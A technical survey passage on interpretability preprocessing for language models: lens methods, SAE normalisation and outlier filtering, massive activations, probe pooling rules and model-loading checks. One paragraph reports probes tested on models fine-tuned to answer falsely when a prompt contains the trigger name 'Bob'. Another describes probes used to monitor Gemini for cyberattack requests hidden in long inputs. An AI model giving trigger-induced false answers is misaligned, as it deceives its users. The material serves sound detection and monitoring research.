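Without the softmax, DoLa seems to help nearly every model, but adding a meaningless constant does too. With the softmax, only Llama 7B and Pythia gain much, and Qwen 2 72B gets considerably worse. On FACTOR, a second test of factual accuracy, Llama 7B improves from 58 to 63 percent, Pythia falls from 51 to 48, and the other models change by at most one point. Da Silva and colleagues report the best of several settings for each model, so these results already favour DoLa.

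They suggest that DoLa fails because its assumption about factual knowledge is wrong. When they traced answers with the logit lens, the probabilities of true and false answers were both very low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer, so comparing early and late layers does little to separate them. The lens's readings also varied between models. On Gemma 2 9B, it gave the top token a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers. The retest used only the logit lens, so it can't fully determine whether the assumption is false or the lens reads the early layers poorly.

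### Lenses on recurrent models

Both lenses have transferred well to models without attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested them on Mamba and RWKV, recurrent language models that carry information forward in a state of fixed size and don't look back at every earlier token. The lenses need only a residual stream to which each layer adds its output, with normalisation at the layer's input. Mamba and RWKV both have this. Some transformers, such as OPT 350M, normalise after each addition instead, and Belrose and colleagues left OPT 350M out of their results for that reason.

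Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three Mamba models, with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for an RWKV model with 3 billion. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

Mamba differed in its early layers, where both lenses tended to show the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both and its early layers almost never show the input token.

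They also tested probes on models fine-tuned to give false answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained the probes on easy questions without "Bob" and tested them on hard questions with it. The best probe on Mamba scored 0.78 at recovering the true answer, and the best on a comparable transformer scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools they tried largely work on recurrent models without changes. One of them, Belrose, also led the tuned lens work, so the result is not fully independent.

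Billa followed this up in 2026 with the logit lens on Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B. As in transformers, its score was zero for the first 70 to 80 percent of the layers and then rose sharply:

| Task family | Mamba's accuracy | Lens's highest score (layer) | RWKV's accuracy | Lens's highest score (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 77.0% | 77.0% (46) | 75.0% | 75.0% (22) |
| Analogies | 55.0% | 55.0% (46) | 67.0% | 67.0% (22) |
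| Word changes | 51.5% | 51.5% (46) | 54.5% | 54.5% (22) |
| Geography | 49.0% | 50.5% (35) | 50.5% | 71.0% (21) |

Neither model could do the arithmetic. For geography, the logit lens showed the correct answer at layer 21 of RWKV far more often than the model gave it. The lens is untrained and could not have added the answers, so later layers must have replaced many of them with other tokens.

The other rows suggest why the score on Qwen was so low at the last layer. Counting layers from zero, the lens matches the model's accuracy at layer 46 of Mamba and layer 22 of RWKV, then drops at the next layer, which is the last in each model. This would happen if the vector labelled as the next-to-last layer was the finished residual stream, and the one labelled as the last was the same vector after the final normalisation. The lens would then have normalised it a second time and applied the learned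 multipliers γ twice. If the same thing happened on Qwen, the tuned lens raised the score from 0.002 to 0.576 largely by learning to undo a preprocessing mistake, which a user who had tried only the tuned lens would not have noticed.

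## Rescaling activations and dropping outlier tokens

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from a sample of activations, so it can represent only what that sample contains. Researchers usually alter the sample before training. They subtract a mean, rescale the vectors, and often leave out the first token of each text or any token whose vector is unusually long. (A vector's length, written ‖x‖, is also called its norm.)

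### One constant or one divisor per token

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They divided the activations by a fixed constant:

x′ = x / √(average of ‖x‖² over the dataset)

They did this so that the same training settings would work at every layer. Their training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active entries)

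where x̂ is the reconstruction. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, the first term becomes 100 times as large and the second stays the same, so the same λ produces a much less sparse SAE. After training, Lieberum and colleagues built the constant into the SAE's weights, which makes this step an exact rewrite. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did the same for Gemma 3, with a separate constant for each layer when one model covers several. Stevens, in a practical guide, recommends a constant that makes the average length √d, where d is the number of entries, so that settings carry over between models of different sizes.

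OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used a different divisor for every token. With μ the mean of the token's own entries,

x′ = (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖

This is LayerNorm without its learned multipliers and offsets, apart from a constant factor. OpenAI's researchers also measured reconstruction errors on the rescaled vectors. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains a single SAE on activations from several layers with very different scales, so it divides by each token's standard deviation, which again differs only by a constant factor. It stores each token's mean and standard deviation so that it can undo the step later.

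Consider two tokens with the vectors (1, −1) and (5, −5). Dividing each by its own length turns both into (0.71, −0.71), so the SAE's features are identical for the two tokens. Storing the original lengths restores the difference in the reconstruction, but not in the features. Dividing both vectors by the same constant, about 5.1 in this example, gives (0.20, −0.20) and (0.98, −0.98), so the second is still five times as long as the first.

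Rescaling each token's activation vector to the same length discards information the model uses. The next layer normalises its input, but it adds its output to the original vector. Adding (1, 1) to (1, −1) turns the vector by 45 degrees, while adding it to (5, −5) turns it by only about 11. Later layers therefore have more difficulty changing the direction of a long vector, and an SAE trained on the rescaled vectors can't show which ones were long.

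### Massive activations and attention sinks

The longest activation vectors in a language model are usually long because of a handful of entries. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these entries massive activations. They loosely define a massive activation as one whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for its layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

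LLaMA2-7B has massive activations in only two dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Across 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so its value carries little information about the text.

The model nevertheless depends on them. Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks:

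| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like the constant bias in a linear layer.

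Massive activations also explain attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little content. Normalisation divides such a token's vector by its very large norm, which leaves two large entries and shrinks the rest to nearly zero. The token's key and value are therefore nearly the same in every text, so a head that attends to it adds nearly the same vector each time. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every head, it performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

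*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that these values emerge within a single layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one entry in the input to one MLP, which triggers them once it passes a threshold.

### How a few tokens dominate the loss

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, left out activations with extremely large norms "to stabilize the reconstruction objective". These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, where they occurred especially on the first token. Lieberum and colleagues instead left out start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens.

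A good argument for such filters is that a single outlier token can dominate a squared-error loss. Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 100 while each of the others has length 1. The first vector's squared length is 10,000, compared with 127 for all the others together, so it accounts for 98.7 percent of the total. A 1 percent error in reconstructing it adds as much to the loss as reconstructing an ordinary token's vector as zero.

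The usual measure of an SAE's quality has the same problem. It is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained:

unexplained share = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. They attribute this to massive activations. If w is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

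unexplained share outside the direction ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

On Qwen2.5 7B, their SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but left 33.0 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The dominant direction also distorts which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for matching features in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each SAE had used a different set of features to represent the dominant direction.

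Dividing each token's activation vector by its length makes the score less misleading but doesn't always improve the SAE. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall share in the original units, but 1.03 times after rescaling. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen2.5 7B with OpenAI's recipe, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction rose from 32 to 47 percent.

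### Which tokens a filter catches

Leaving out the first token is the simplest filter, but it works only for some models. Delisle and Tan measured the dominant direction's share of the variance, in percent, before and after leaving tokens out:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
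| Llama 3.1 8B, no start marker added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |

In the two rows for Llama, the same filter can succeed or fail depending on how the user prepares the text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports a similar case in Mistral 7B, whose massive activations occur on the first full stop unless the text begins with a start marker. In Mixtral, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on words such as "and" and "of".

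A filter based on length catches these tokens wherever they occur, but the result depends on the cutoff, which *Qwen-Scope* does not specify. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same tokens, about 0.8 percent of the total. At layer 30, the two lower cutoffs still removed 0.8 percent, but the highest removed none and left 75 percent of the variance along one direction.

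### What an SAE trained on filtered data can't show

To test the effect of filtering, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with and without the tokens whose vectors were more than ten times the median length. The table gives the unexplained share outside the dominant direction for ordinary tokens, the overall unexplained share for all tokens, and the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations:

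| Model | Training data | Ordinary tokens, outside the direction | All tokens, overall | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Unfiltered | 0.136 | 0.004 | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 Small | Filtered | 0.134 | 3.533 | 5.32 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Unfiltered | 0.229 | 0.009 | 3.20 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Filtered | 0.228 | 0.080 | 3.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unfiltered | 0.278 | 0.0004 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Filtered | 0.343 | 0.315 | 2.87 |
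| Gemma-2-2B | Unfiltered | 0.198 | 0.044 | 3.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Filtered | 0.195 | 6.438 | 3.77 |

Although the extreme tokens dominated the loss, filtering them out barely improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens in three models and made it worse in Qwen. The SAEs were small and trained on five million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering helps to stabilise much larger training runs, which was the Qwen Team's aim.

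The filtered SAEs failed on the tokens excluded from their training. A released *Qwen-Scope* SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B left a 1.02 share of the variance unexplained on all tokens, and 0.24 once Delisle and Tan removed the tokens with the longest activation vectors. A share above 1 is worse than predicting the average activation every time.

Users who insert an SAE trained without outlier tokens can avoid damaging the model by leaving those tokens' activations unchanged. But the SAE provides no evidence about what those tokens do. If its dictionary has no feature for attention sinks, one can't conclude that the model represents nothing at those tokens. A circuit traced through its features will also omit the sinks' constant contribution to later tokens. Published scores for the SAE describe only the tokens that passed the filter.

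How much this matters depends on the question. Delisle and Tan tried to use a token's position along the dominant direction to predict how uncertain each model was about the next word. That position explained only 2 to 6 percent of the variation in uncertainty, while the rest of the activation explained 60 to 78 percent. The direction therefore carries little information about this aspect of the text, which supports leaving it out of a study of content.

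The direction still matters to the computation. Replacing every token's value along it with the overall average raised the loss of Qwen2.5 7B from 2.58 to 8.44 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for each token's position instead fully restored Llama's loss but left Qwen's at 4.44, so the value in Qwen must depend on more than position.

Special tokens may deserve more attention in chat models. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) improved a model's answers by using SAEs to change the activations of special tokens (*Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*). An SAE trained without those tokens would be poorly suited to finding such interventions.

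Standard benchmarks can miss failures on extreme tokens. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared 72 SAEs trained at different numerical precisions. Lower precision seemed to barely reduce performance on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, but it increased reconstruction error on rare tokens with large activations.

Delisle and Tan propose an alternative that keeps every token. They subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the most affected models, only 4 to 39.5 percent of the 50 most important features had recurred in another training run, and this method raised that share to between 73 and 99.5 percent. The unexplained share outside the direction fell by 0.8 to 33.9 percent. The SAE still learns no interpretable features for the direction itself, but the model receives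 that component intact.

### High-norm patches and register tokens

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, but not in a third, MAE. These activations appear on different patches in different images, so a filter can't identify them by position.

Darcet and colleagues (2023) found that vision transformers reuse background patches for internal computation and give them unusually long vectors. They added register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image, for the model to use instead. They hypothesised that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of DINOv2, so the registers seem to act mainly as constants, at least for classification.

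Registers also change what an SAE's overall score means. In the smaller DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 96.2 percent of the variance in the patch tokens. SAEs left 1.3 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3 percent of the variance outside this direction. In a version trained with registers, the direction held only 4.0 percent of the variance, and SAEs left 42.8 percent unexplained overall and 44.1 percent outside it. The overall score was much worse with registers because a single well-reconstructed direction no longer made up most of the variance.

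Registers can be added to existing models without retraining. Using a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, Delisle and Tan moved the output of 50 neurons into an added token, which also reduced the direction's share to 4.0 percent. When they moved the output of only two neurons, the share stayed at 75.7 percent. They left the registers out of the SAE's training data, which removes no part of the image, unlike filtering out high-norm patches.

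The OSU NLP Group, which maintains a library for training SAEs on vision models, had a similar problem with an outlier that disrupted training. The group suppressed it by recording activations after LayerNorm. This also removes differences in length between the tokens' activation vectors, much as OpenAI's recipe does.

### Cosine similarity and standardising

Large entries can also mislead tools that compare activations directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

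cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It ignores length, but a large entry that both vectors share can still dominate it. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If both gain a third entry of 100, it rises to 0.9999.

Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that this happens in real models. According to Sun and colleagues, the pair found values of up to 3,000 in a few dimensions of GPT-2's next-to-last layer, and these dimensions dominated several standard measures of similarity. This weakened earlier claims that a model's vectors all lie in a narrow cone, which researchers had often inferred from a high average similarity between unrelated words. A few dimensions with large shared values would give the same average even if the vectors were spread evenly in all the others.

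Measures of variance can mislead in the same way. In Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 64 percent of the variance at the last layer, but only 6 percent after the final normalisation. Someone who measured only the residual stream would greatly overestimate how much one direction dominates the input to the unembedding.

A common remedy is to standardise each dimension i,

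zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the dataset. Subtracting the mean removes the constant third entry in the example, and dividing by the standard deviation stops a widely varying dimension from outweighing the others.

But standardising also erases real differences in how much the dimensions vary. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets the same weight as one with a standard deviation of 2. If the small variation is noise, standardising makes it 200 times as large relative to the other dimension. Whitening standardises activations along their principal components. When Delisle and Tan used it to train SAEs on Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39 percent but made the total error 2.4 times as large.

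Standardising works best for dimensions that are large on most tokens. Sun and colleagues identified 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained massive activations. In a dimension with massive activations, a few tokens determine the standard deviation. If one token in 128 has the value 2,500 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation over all tokens is about 220. Dividing by it shrinks the variation among ordinary tokens to about 0.002, so the dimension contributes almost nothing to comparisons between them. Computing the mean and standard deviation without the extreme tokens avoids this.

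## Pooling activations over tokens and prompts

A language model produces 500 activation vectors at every layer for a 500-token text, but many questions about the text, such as whether it contains a threat, need a single answer. The image classifiers described in the opening section average over positions before they classify, so an interpretability tool can do the same. A language model predicts each next token from one position and never computes a summary of the whole text, so the researcher has to choose a pooling rule.

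### Linear probes and their pooling rules

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. For a token with vector x, its score is w · x plus a constant, where w holds the learned weights. A high score means that the concept in question is probably present. With sₜ = w · xₜ for token t of n, the usual rules are:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
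|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) · Σₜ sₜ |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ |
| Last token | sₙ |
| Class token | the score of the class token alone |
| Learned weighting | Σₜ aₜsₜ, with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ) |

A probe with a learned weighting is called an attention probe, and training fits q and w together. Class-token pooling works only in models that have a class token. In a language model that generates text, each token attends only to earlier ones, so the last token is the only one whose activation can depend on the whole text.

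### What the mean and the maximum lose

If one token in a 500-token text scores 10 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.02 and the maximum is 10. In a 50-token text, the same token would give a mean of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.1 on the mean would detect it only in the shorter text.

The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances of a high score from noise alone. Suppose every token's score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 500 such values is about 3.0 on average, and the highest of 100,000 is about 4.4. A threshold of 4 would wrongly flag 1.6 percent of harmless 500-token texts but 96 percent of harmless 100,000-token texts. In practice, neighbouring tokens' scores are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the risk of a false positive would still grow with length.

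The maximum is also poor at detecting a concept that is spread thinly over many tokens. If every token in a 500-token text scores 0.2 higher than usual, the mean and the maximum both rise by 0.2. This is more than four times the mean's standard deviation of 0.045, but the maximum already varies by about 0.4 between texts.

Averaging signed values can remove a feature completely. If a feature is +4 on ten tokens of praise in a review and −4 on ten tokens of criticism, its mean is the same as for a review with no opinion. Gradients cancel in the same way when Grad-CAM averages them over an image. One remedy is covariance pooling, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes as capturing how activations vary together across the sequence. It uses products of activations, so +4 and −4 both contribute +16.

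Mean pooling shrinks a difference at a single token more when the text is longer. Some probes use contrast pairs, in which the same claim appears twice with different endings. If only the final token differs, all the earlier vectors are identical, and the difference between the two means is the final token's difference divided by the number of tokens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses five datasets whose median claim lengths range from 11 to 187 tokens, so mean pooling would shrink the same difference far more in some datasets than in others.

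### How pooling changed the verdict on SAE probes

A probe can also take an SAE's features as its input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They used only the last token and chose between SAE probes and five ordinary kinds of probe using validation data. They selected SAE probes for 14 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

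In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on the model's activations. They took the maximum of each SAE feature over all tokens, and did the same for each entry of the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this made the activation baseline too weak, because a single entry is unlikely to mean anything by itself.

If two tokens have the vectors (3, −1) and (−2, 4), taking the maximum of each entry gives (3, 4), a vector that neither token had. With w = (1, 1), both tokens score 2, but the pooled vector scores 7. The pooled vector also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. In a model with RMSNorm, negating every weight that writes or reads the first entry leaves the output unchanged, but the pooled vector becomes (2, 4). SAE features avoid this problem because their coefficients are never negative, and a feature's maximum is its strongest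 occurrence in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 randomly chosen datasets with different pooling rules:

| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | Share of datasets won by SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two rules | Better of last token and learned weighting | 8.7% |

Pooling made the SAE probes' apparent win rate nine times as high, and giving the ordinary probes a suitable pooling rule then cut that rate by more than half. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the table probably covers fewer than 60 datasets, and a few of them account for the changes. The comparison still shows that SAE features can appear better because their probes use more of the text.

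### No rule is best for every concept

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise those in which a mistake could do serious harm, then tested the probes on other datasets. Attention probes and mean pooling were among the best, while the last token did consistently badly. The maximum came close to the best rules only on medical data, where a few specific words may determine the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that in most of the other conversations the stakes depend on context from all the tokens. Someone who had tested only the last token would have underestimated how much the model represents about the stakes.

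With few training examples, mean pooling did better than the attention probe's learned weighting. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that, on short stories, simple averaging underperformed and softmax weighting often concentrated on a single token.

For other tasks, the last token is clearly the best choice. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), GPT-2's last token gave 84.6 percent top-10 accuracy at predicting the next word of simple stories, compared with 38.8 percent for the mean and 36.0 percent for the maximum. This is expected, because training puts exactly that information at the last position. The best rule can vary even between related tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token was best for detecting environmental topics in companies' language, while the maximum was best for social and governance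 topics.

Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 19 rules, 17 concepts and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the concept above one without it:

| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical pooling over windows | 0.780 |
| Weighting by attention | 0.770 |
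| Mean | 0.770 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The first token is at chance because it cannot attend to anything that follows. The other differences look small, partly because six of the concepts were so easy that nearly any rule worked. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The method for finding the concept's direction mattered more on average. Taking the difference between the mean activations of the two classes scored 0.737 across all rules, while an alternative method scored 0.591.

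Four of the hardest concepts averaged 0.39 to 0.41, clearly below chance. Agarwal attributes the failures on the hardest concepts to the models' representations, but these four scores may reflect how Agarwal split the data. The negative examples for these concepts were rewrites of the positive ones, so if the cross-validation separated a passage from its rewrite, a probe trained on one would tend to mislabel the other.

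### Probes on very long inputs

The trade-off between the mean and the maximum is worst on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attack prompts they trained on had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long test prompts, they hid attack requests among software code or added code to harmless requests. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

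They chose each probe's threshold on short prompts. The table gives error rates in percent:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Sum of several maxima | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
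| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |

The mean probe misses nearly every long attack, but a test on short text would not have revealed this, because its error rate on short attacks is within the range of the other probes' rates. The 20 maxima make the opposite error, flagging most harmless long prompts.

The attention probe fails because its weights must add up to one. If all other tokens have q · x = 0, a single token needs a q · x of about 6.2 to receive half the weight in a 500-token text, and about 13.7 in a 900,000-token text. Kramár and colleagues describe this probe as triggering too often on long inputs, but in their own results it misses attacks and raises no false alarms.

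Averaging within short windows and then taking the maximum combines the advantages of the mean and the maximum. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a 500-token text each score 2 before noise is added, with the same noise as before. They raise the overall mean by only 0.04, which is less than the standard deviation of that mean. The highest single score among them is about 3.5, only slightly above the 3.0 that noise alone produces. Their window average is about 2, whereas the highest window average from noise alone is below 1.

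Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the windowed probe in their further experiments. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini.

### Averaging over prompts

Researchers also average activations over prompts to isolate what the prompts have in common. A prompt might list "hot → cold, tall → short" and end with "big →", so that the model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd and colleagues (2024) tried to capture such a task in a function vector. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the task, then added up the averages for a selected set of heads:

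function vector = Σ over selected heads of (mean output over prompts)

Averaging over prompts is meant to remove the effect of particular words and keep the task. But if a head represented the same task as (3, 0) in half of the prompts and (−3, 0) in the other half, the average would be zero. Hendel and colleagues (2023) did not average. They used the hidden state at one position and one layer, taken from a single prompt, as their task vector.

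Researchers test either vector by giving the model a new word without examples and changing the model's hidden state h at one layer. They add a function vector to the hidden state (h ← h + λ · v, where λ sets the vector's strength) or replace the hidden state with a task vector (h ← v). If the vector contains the task, the model should answer as though it had seen the examples.

Da Silva and colleagues, whose retest of DoLa appeared earlier, also tested these two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples:

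| Share of accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| 75% | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| 90% | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| 100% | 12 | 28 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for every combination. For the third column, Da Silva and colleagues also tried eight strengths and eight head counts, and kept the best result, measured on only 50 test words. The best of many noisy results tends to rise with the number of attempts, just as the maximum over tokens rises with the length of a text.

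The retest gives little evidence about the effect of averaging. Function vectors did better than task vectors with the best settings and worse with the default ones, but the two methods also differ in which activations they use, how many examples each prompt contains, and whether they add the vector to the model's activations or replace them with it. A direct test would average task vectors over prompts and change nothing else.

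It covers layer choice in much more detail. Task vectors often worked well at one layer but poorly on average across layers, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Some models didn't respond at any layer. Many models that failed at strength λ = 1 improved at other values. Averaging may contribute to this, because the mean of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their average length. For example, (4, 3) and (4, −3) each have length 5, but their mean, (4, 0), has length 4.

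The results also weaken the assumption that a few heads encode the task. For naming capital cities in Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation into English worked best with relatively few heads, whereas translation from English needed 64 or 128.

### The function applied before averaging

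Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, examined averaging in another setting, the search for the tokens that activate a neuron. One can rank tokens by the neuron's average pre-activation, or by its average activation over many contexts. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, recorded its pre-activations, and changed only the function applied to them before averaging. The table shows how well the top tokens agreed with those ranked by average pre-activation, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

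| Function applied before averaging | Top 8 tokens | Top 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 67 | 55 |
| Softplus | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| Sigmoid | 98.8 | 98.9 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive, and sigmoid maps every value to between 0 and 1. Both always rise with their input. GELU falls until its input reaches about −0.75, then rises, and about 60 percent of the pre-activations were in the falling range. GELU reverses the order of tokens in that range, because a higher pre-activation gives a lower output.

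The damage comes from applying a function that reverses part of the order and then averaging its output, not from the cancellation of positive and negative values described above. Pre-activations are signed too, and averaging them directly would give perfect agreement here because that average is the standard of comparison. Oskin found supporting evidence by training new models with softplus and sigmoid. A neuron's weights identified its top eight tokens with a score of about 80 in the softplus model and 78 in the sigmoid model, compared with 59 in the GELU model.

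The choice of average also affects which tokens come out on top. Oskin compared each token's mean activation with its mean rank among the tokens in each context. In the GELU model, the two lists of top eight tokens overlapped by 63 percent. Mean activation favours tokens that sometimes have a very strong effect. For example, a token that activates a neuron at 10 in one context and at 0 in nine others has a mean of 1.0, so it ranks above a token that activates the neuron at 0.9 every time. Mean rank can put the second token first because it favours tokens with a reliable effect.

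## Measuring what a preprocessing step removed

Oskin could trace the poor agreement between token rankings to GELU because nothing else changed between the comparisons. A user can test any preprocessing step the same way, by holding everything else fixed and measuring its effect on the data and the model. The results also show whether a later conclusion depends on the step.

As a running example, suppose a user wants to use NMF to factorise the neurons of one gated MLP layer in an eight-billion-parameter language model. The layer has 14,336 neurons with activations a = SiLU(g) · u. Because NMF needs non-negative data, the user replaces each activation with a′ = max(a, 0). All measurements for this example are invented.

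### Checking that the loaded model matches the original

Most researchers get open models from HuggingFace, whose Transformers library contains the standard code for running them. Until version 3, TransformerLens rewrote every architecture in its own code so that one analysis script worked on all of them. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls any divergence from HuggingFace's version "a latent source of bugs". Version 3 wraps HuggingFace's code in a common interface, and its test suite compares the wrapped model's outputs with the original's. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a smaller library that also wraps HuggingFace's code.

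The basic check is to run both versions on the same text and find the largest difference between their logits. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers and the two versions may add them in a different order. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical sizes. In 32-bit precision, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005, and anything from 0.0001 upwards is suspicious. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, differences of up to 0.01 are normal, so a bug that shifts the logits by 0.005 would go unnoticed. Repeating the comparison in 64-bit precision settles doubtful cases, because it shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves a difference caused by a bug unchanged.

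Most of the known bugs are specific to an architecture. A conversion can easily miss the embedding scaling in Gemma and T5, or the soft cap that limits the size of Gemma 2's logits. It can also wire a gated MLP as if it were a plain one. The guide recommends starting with a single token and comparing the two versions component by component to find where they first differ.

Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral are harder to check because they send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. If two MLPs have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one receives the token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the absolute errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. It recommends using higher precision or leaving the weights unprocessed.

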